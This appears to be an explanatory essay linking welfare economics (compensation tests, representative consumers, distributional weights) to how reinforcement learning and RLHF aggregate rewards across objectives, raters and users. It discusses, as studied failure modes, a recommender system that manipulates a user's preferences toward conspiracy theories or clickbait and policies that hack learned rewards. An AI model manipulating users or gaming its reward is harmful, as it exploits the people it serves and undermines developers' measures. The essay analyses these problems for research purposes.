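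An improvement on every objective is meaningful without any weights, but a rise in a weighted total isn't meaningful if the weights change. Suppose three policies have returns of (2, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3) on two objectives. Moving from the first policy to the second gains 0.7 with weights of (0.9, 0.1). Moving from the second to the third then gains 2.4 with weights of (0.1, 0.9), and moving from the third back to the first gains 0.5 with weights of (0.5, 0.5). The measured gains add up to 3.6, although training has returned to the first policy.

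Some methods adjust a weight to enforce a limit. *IR³* (2026) describes one that splits a learned reward into a part that seems legitimate and a part that reflects hacking. It subtracts λ times the hacking part, raises λ when average hacking exceeds a ceiling, and lowers λ otherwise. If the legitimate part is 5 and the hacking part is 2, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the total from 3 to 1 without any change in the policy. Developers can avoid mistaking this drop for a worse policy by tracking the two parts separately.

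A revised specification raises the same problem as a change in tastes. Suppose a developer first chooses the rewards (0, 2, 3) and trains a policy that always takes *c*, then decides that (0, 3, 2) is right and trains one that always takes *b*. The reported return is 3 both times. The return rises from 2 to 3 under the new specification but falls from 3 to 2 under the old one. A developer who believes the revision corrected a mistake should score both policies by the new specification. That comparison measures how much the policy improved, but it cannot show that the revision was wise.

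### Users whose preferences the system influences

When a system changes what its users want, the designer has to decide whose preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to include this case by adding the user's state of mind to the model. The system's actions can change this state of mind, which determines the reward.

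In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob values each showing at −100 at first, and at 100 once he is convinced. Over ten steps, a system that always shows them scores −1,000 by the original Bob's weights and 1,000 by the convinced Bob's. If each step is scored by Bob's weights at the time, the first contributes −100 and the other nine contribute 900, for a total of 800.

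Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a drawback in each:

| Whose weights judge | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| The user at the start | Can prevent a real change of mind |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping them improve beyond that |
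| The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The user now, looking only one step ahead | Still allows quick manipulation and limits what the system can do |
| One version of the user that the designer considers right | The designer has to choose it |
| All versions, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

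A system that uses the initial weights may still change a person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he then values each step at −10.

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably help. A longer horizon gives it more opportunities to influence users and more time to benefit from doing so. But a system with a short horizon can fail to account for the later harm from its influence. For example, a recommender system may show clickbait that raises engagement today but destroys trust later.

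Checking a reward model on the new policy's own outputs is also less useful when the raters are users whom the policy has already changed, because the check then applies the final self's weights. Once Bob is convinced, he will sincerely rate the conspiracy theories highly, and a reward model retrained on his ratings will reward the system for showing more of them. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about locked-in preferences, which periodic retraining may only record again. Developers could ask people who have not used the system to rate its outputs, but those people might also fail to value what a user had learned from a good teacher.

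The last objective in the table protects every version of the user, so it avoids the need for weights, just as an improvement on every objective does. In Bob's case it permits only inaction. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but piano practice that Bob dreads at first and later loves could have the same rewards and transitions, and many people would then want the system to encourage him. A designer who wants to treat the two cases differently therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

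## Totals over many people and many users

Different people can disagree about the same policy, just as the original Bob and the convinced Bob do. The revealed-preference test applies only to one chooser with one ranking, but a country's consumption is the sum of what many people bought, and nobody chose that sum over last year's. Suppose prices stay at (1, 1) while Ann's spending falls from 10 to 5 and Ben's rises from 10 to 20. Both indexes rise by 25 per cent, although Ann is worse off. Testing each person separately shows Ann's loss and Ben's gain, but not whether his gain matters more.

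### Compensation tests

In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's is a value judgement and has no place in economics. HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts Roy Harrod's objection. If Robbins was right, economists could not even recommend repealing the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on grain, because landowners lost by it. Economists then proposed three tests that avoid such comparisons:

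- **Kaldor (1939):** after the change, the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off.
- **Hicks:** before the change, the losers could not have bribed the gainers to give it up. No way of sharing out the old totals would make everyone better off than they are after the change.
- **Scitovsky (1941):** the change passes both of the other tests.

The payments are hypothetical. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought that whether landlords should actually receive compensation was a political question.

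Scitovsky added the double test because two situations can each pass Kaldor's test against the other. Suppose Ann's utility is 2 × bread + cloth, and Ben's is bread + 2 × cloth. The country has 10 loaves and 4 metres of cloth in the earlier year, and 4 loaves and 10 metres in the later one.

| Situation | Ann's bread and cloth | Ben's bread and cloth | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
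| Earlier year | (1, 0) | (9, 4) | 2 | 17 |
| Later year | (4, 9) | (0, 1) | 17 | 2 |
| Later totals, shared differently | (2, 0) | (2, 10) | 4 | 22 |
| Earlier totals, shared differently | (10, 2) | (0, 2) | 22 | 4 |

Ann gains from the change and Ben loses. She could give him 2 loaves and 9 metres, which would leave both better off than in the earlier year, so the change passes Kaldor's test. But the reverse change passes too, because Ben could compensate Ann out of the earlier totals.

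Measuring gains in money does not remove the contradiction. At the later prices of (2, 1), Ann would pay up to 15 for the change, and Ben would need 7.5 to make up for it, so the change seems to bring a net gain of 7.5. By symmetry, changing back also seems to bring a net gain of 7.5.

Scitovsky's double test ranks neither year above the other, but William Gorman showed in 1955 that it can rank G above D and D above F without ranking G above F. Its result also depends on how people share the goods. The third row of the table passes the test against the earlier year, while the second row, which has the same totals, does not.

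### What a higher total shows about what could be distributed

In 1950 Samuelson proposed comparing every way of sharing out the old totals with every way of sharing out the new ones. The later year is better in this sense only if, for any utilities Ann and Ben could have had with the old totals, some division of the new totals would give both of them more. In the example, neither year is better. Either year's totals can give Ann and Ben a utility of 12 each. The cloth-heavy totals leave more for Ann when Ben gets more than 12, and the bread-heavy totals leave more for Ben when Ann gets more than 12.

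A rise in the total at the new prices shows something weaker, that the change passes Hicks's test: no way of sharing out the old quantities of goods would make everyone better off than they are now. Montesano (2007), in *The Compensation Principle and the National Income Test*, sets out the argument for an economy without production. If such a division existed, each person's share would cost more at the new prices than what that person buys now, because otherwise they would have bought it. The old quantities would then cost more in total than the new ones, which contradicts the rise.

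Samuelson concluded that a rise in the weighted total does not show that the new possibilities are better throughout. Suppose the economy moves from the first row of the table to the third. Relative prices are (1, 2) in both, because Ben buys both goods and values a metre of cloth at two loaves. The weighted total rises from 18 to 24, so both indexes are 1.33. But the old total quantities could have given Ann a utility of 20 and Ben 8, while the new quantities give Ann at most 18, even if she takes everything.

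With production, even the weaker result fails. If we reverse the direction of one of Montesano's examples, the total at the new prices rises from 30 to 38.1. But firms in the old economy could have made a different mix of goods, worth 126 at those prices, and both consumers would have been better off than they are after the change.

The more familiar objection to compensation tests is that nobody pays the compensation. Ian Little doubted that many people would call a community wealthier because the rich had gained enough to overcompensate the poor but had not compensated them. Hicks answered that if a society applies the test consistently, those who lose from one change will probably gain from others, but nothing guarantees this. The argument continues over free trade, where Glick and Lozada object that economists can conclude that the winners' gains outweigh the losers' losses only by making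 an unrealistic assumption about welfare.

### Conditions that restore the inference

In 1956 Samuelson gave a condition under which a country does behave like a single chooser. Let X be the total bundle and W a function of everyone's utilities. If the government always shares out X in the best way, welfare depends only on X:

W*(X) = max W(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)) subject to x₁ + … + xₙ = X.

The revealed-preference argument then applies to W* as it does to one person's utility. But the condition requires a government that can move any amount between people without cost and has already reached the best distribution. Fleurbaey points out that the argument fails if either part is missing. If the present distribution is not the best one, welfare can rise even when total consumption falls. If taxes discourage work, the best available policy usually leaves an extra pound worth more to some people than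 to others, so its effect on welfare depends on who gets it.

Another approach is to hold people's shares of income fixed. The economist A. C. Pigou conjectured that a rise in real national income would then always indicate an improvement if the people and their tastes stayed the same. Moore and Chipman (1980), in *Real National Income with Homothetic Preferences and a Fixed Distribution of Income*, assume that preferences are homothetic, so that a person who becomes richer while prices stay the same still buys goods in the same proportions. They prove that Pigou's conjecture then holds if and only if everyone's preferences are also identical. The result is the same whether "improvement" means that everyone gains or only that the gainers could compensate the losers.

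For example, suppose Ann always spends three quarters of her money on bread and Ben a quarter, and each has half of all income. Ann's utility is bread^¾ × cloth^¼, and Ben's is bread^¼ × cloth^¾. Total bread and cloth go from (8, 8) at prices (1, 1) to (6, 14) at prices (7, 3). The old-price index is 1.25 and the new-price index is 1.05, the same as for the household that moved from (4, 4) to (3, 7).

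| | Before | After | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (6, 2) | (4.5, 3.5) | 4.56 → 4.23 |
| Ben | (2, 6) | (1.5, 10.5) | 4.56 → 6.46 |

Ann loses because bread has become scarce. If Ben gave her half a loaf, both would be better off than before, but nothing in the market requires him to. With identical homothetic preferences, each person would buy a fixed share of every good, so everyone would gain or lose together.

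### The representative consumer

Together, Ann and Ben buy exactly what a single consumer with W = x₁x₂ would buy. Economists call this a representative consumer. This one gains from the change, although Ann loses. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, reports a worse case, which Michael Jerison found in 1984. Two people have fixed shares of income, and a representative consumer makes the same choices as the two of them together. Moving from situation b to situation a makes the representative consumer better off but both people worse off.

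A simpler example shows how such a disagreement can arise. Suppose two people both have W = x₁x₂ and each moves from (2, 9) to (4, 4), so W falls from 18 to 16 for both. By Afriat's inequalities, their combined purchases also fit a well-behaved utility function that ranks the second total higher. An economist who chose that function would report a gain. Observing more purchases could correct this mistake. It could not do so in Jerison's example, because the representative already makes the right choices and differs from the two people only in which situation it prefers.

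### Dividing a change into a total and who gains

Fleurbaey gives a formula that separates the total from its distribution. Let βᵢ be the increase in W per unit of extra money spent on person i, and β̄ the average of these values over n people. For a small change,

dW = β̄ p·dX + Σᵢ (βᵢ − β̄)(p·dxᵢ − p·dX/n).

The first term is the change in the total, valued at the average β. The second is positive if people with a high β get more than an equal share of the change.

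Suppose Ann is poor, with a β of 3, and Ben is rich, with a β of 1. Ann loses 1 unit of consumption and Ben gains 2. Total consumption rises by 1, and β̄ is 2, so the first term is 2. The second term is (3 − 2)(−1 − 0.5) + (1 − 2)(2 − 0.5) = −3. The two terms add up to −1, so welfare falls by 1 even though total consumption rises.

The first term is useful when the second appears next to it. Reporting the first term alone, with a note that it ignores distribution, is not enough. Fleurbaey warns against reading much into it, because we can often describe a catastrophe as an even greater catastrophe combined with something good.

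Sen's *Real National Income* builds the distribution into the weights. Each good has a separate weight for each person, so a loaf for Ann and a loaf for Ben count as different goods. If everyone faces the same market prices, the weighted total simplifies to

α₁ p·x₁ + … + αₙ p·xₙ,

where αᵢ is the importance of an extra unit of spending by person i. This is the test with supporting weights again, with someone's judgement about distribution added to the market prices. It requires W to be quasi-concave in everyone's quantities, the many-person version of convex preferences.

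One option is to give the poorest person the largest weight and lower the weight in equal steps up to the richest. The weighted total is then total consumption times (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. If consumption rises by 10 per cent and G rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the weighted total falls by about 6 per cent. But Fleurbaey notes that such weights respect people's own preferences only under very restrictive conditions on how their spending changes with income.

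Choosing exact weights is sometimes unnecessary. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, value both situations at the later prices and add up spending from the poorest person upwards. If the running total is higher in the later situation at every point, welfare has risen by every measure that treats people alike, counts any gain as good and does not favour inequality. For example, a change in spending from (10, 30) to (12, 29) passes this test, because the poorest person has 12 instead of 10 and the two together have 41 instead of 40. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same strictly concave utility function.

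Comparing each year's incomes at that year's own prices is not enough. In another of their examples, a rich person gives goods to two poorer people, who then buy more of one good and drive up its price. Utilities go from (600, 600, 610) to about (593, 601, 608), so one recipient is worse off and the sum of utilities falls.

### Averages over users and starting states

A policy that serves many users has an average return too. Let Rᵢ be the reward vector of user i and wᵢ that user's weight in the average. Then

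Σᵢ wᵢ (Rᵢ·d) = (Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ)·d.

The average reward vector is the reward vector of a representative user. Jackson and Yariv show in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative whose preferences have the same structure as people's preferences exists only under strong restrictions, including that utilities are linear in the allocation. Most people's utility from goods is not linear, but expected rewards are linear in d. So if a change in d of any size raises the return computed from the average reward vector, it also raises the average of users' returns, which cannot happen if every user loses.

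A change of policy can raise the average return and still leave some users worse off. In the three-action example, suppose 60 per cent of users have the reward (0, 3, 2) and 40 per cent have (0, 2, 3). The average reward is (0, 2.6, 2.4). Switching from always taking *c* to always taking *b* raises the average return from 2.4 to 2.6, but the 40 per cent go from 3 to 2. Half a loaf would have made up for Ann's loss, but a user who gets a better answer can't pass on part of the benefit. If the policy can tell the two groups apart, it can take *b* for the first and *c* for the second, and everyone gets 3.

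Averaging over starting states creates less conflict. With one reward and no limits on the policy, some policy is best from every starting state, because what it does in one state does not restrict what it can do in another. Conflict appears when one neural network handles all the prompts and a change that improves some answers makes others worse. If 99 per cent of prompts gain 0.1 and 1 per cent lose 5, the average return still rises by 0.049.

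### What pooled comparisons optimise

Developers who use human feedback usually don't know each user's reward, and a reward model fitted to many raters' choices may not match the average of the raters' rewards.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters value answer A at 3 and B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value B at 10 and A at 0. The average value is 1.8 for A and 4 for B. If raters make errors in the way that reward models assume, the first group picks A 95 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. A therefore wins 57 per cent of all comparisons, and the fitted model scores it higher than B. The second group's preference is more than three times as strong as the first's, but its raters pick their preferred answer only slightly more often, nearly 100 per cent of the time instead of 95.

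*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such differences hidden context, because the raters' choices depend on information the model doesn't have. It proves that if raters see every pair equally often, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. This happens because the best-fitting model must predict each answer's number of wins correctly, and an answer's predicted wins rise with its score.

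Borda counts can lead to a choice that every user dislikes. Suppose there are two equally large groups and four answers, and raters make no mistakes.

| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average share of wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.53 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 50% | 0.53 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 67% | 1.06 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0 |

C has the highest fitted reward because it always beats D, whereas A and B each beat D only half the time. A policy trained on this reward always gives C, which is worth 2 to every user, although tossing a coin between A and B would be worth 5 to every user. As in Kirman's case, the developer's fitted representative prefers always giving C, but every actual user prefers the coin toss. The average of the true rewards would rank the coin toss above C.

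*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad such results can be. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. In the four-answer example, the ratio is 5/2 = 2.5. The paper uses the standard model of rater error, in which a parameter β sets how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. It finds that RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. When there is a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on which pairs raters see. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons, has a distortion of about β/2, and no method can guarantee less. Even the best method can fall well short of the highest average because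 comparisons give little information about how much people care.

Even when each rater is consistent, pooling can produce cyclic preferences like those that made training oscillate in the work of Chen and colleagues. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

### Worst-group objectives and separate rewards

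One alternative is to maximise the return of the worst-off group, which is concave in d. In the four-answer example, the coin toss between A and B maximises this return. The average return is 5 for both the coin toss and always giving A, even though always giving A leaves group 2 with nothing.

Protecting a small group in this way can greatly reduce everyone else's returns. Suppose one policy gives 99 per cent of users a return of 10 and the rest 4.9, while another gives everyone 5. The worst-group objective selects the second policy, which lowers the average from 9.95 to 5 in order to raise the return of 1 per cent of users by 0.1. This objective also requires more information about the rewards than the average does. Adding a constant, such as 10, to one group's rewards does not change how the average ranks policies, but it can change which group counts as worst off, and comparisons between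 answers do not reveal that constant.

Another option is to fit a separate reward for each group. If the policy is also given each user's group, it can give A to group 1 and B to group 2, and everyone gets 10. Otherwise, the developer still has to decide how to combine the rewards. Small groups provide little data. In a set of 30,000 comparisons, a group that supplied 1 per cent has only 300, so the margin of error on an evenly split choice is nearly 6 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for the whole set. The developer also has to know which differences between raters matter. Sorting raters by country does not help if they disagree about how long an answer should be, and differences within each group are still pooled.

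### Endorsing the weights

A designer may reply that the average is W. If a service exists to do as much good as possible in total, larger gains to some users justify losses to others, and no compensation is necessary. This position is coherent, and the average return then measures exactly what the designer wants. But the designer has to accept three things about the weights.

First, a unit of reward has to mean the same for everyone. Pigou (1951) argued in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* that, without a special reason to think otherwise, we may presume that the same amount of goods gives similar satisfaction to representative members of two groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and Leeds. That is a reasonable starting point for goods, but it does not justify treating units of a fitted reward as equal across people. The usual model estimates the size of a preference from how consistently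 people choose, so it fits larger rewards for decisive raters than for hesitant ones with just as much at stake.

Second, the weights have to reflect how much each person should count, but in practice they often reflect how much data each person supplied. If the average is over conversations, someone who has a hundred a week counts a hundred times as much as someone who has one. A loss of 1 to the worst-served user also counts the same as a loss of 1 to the best-served. A designer who objects to this can give badly served users larger weights, as Sen did for the poor, but then has to update the weights as the returns change.

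Third, the designer has to decide what to do with the weights when the users change. Suppose two equally large groups have returns of 8 and 4, so the average is 6. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to 6.67, although the policy is the same and nobody is better off. Fleurbaey similarly notes that the argument for national totals applies to a given population with given preferences, not to comparisons between two populations. Keeping the original weights prevents the false improvement, but the average then describes the original user population rather than the current one.
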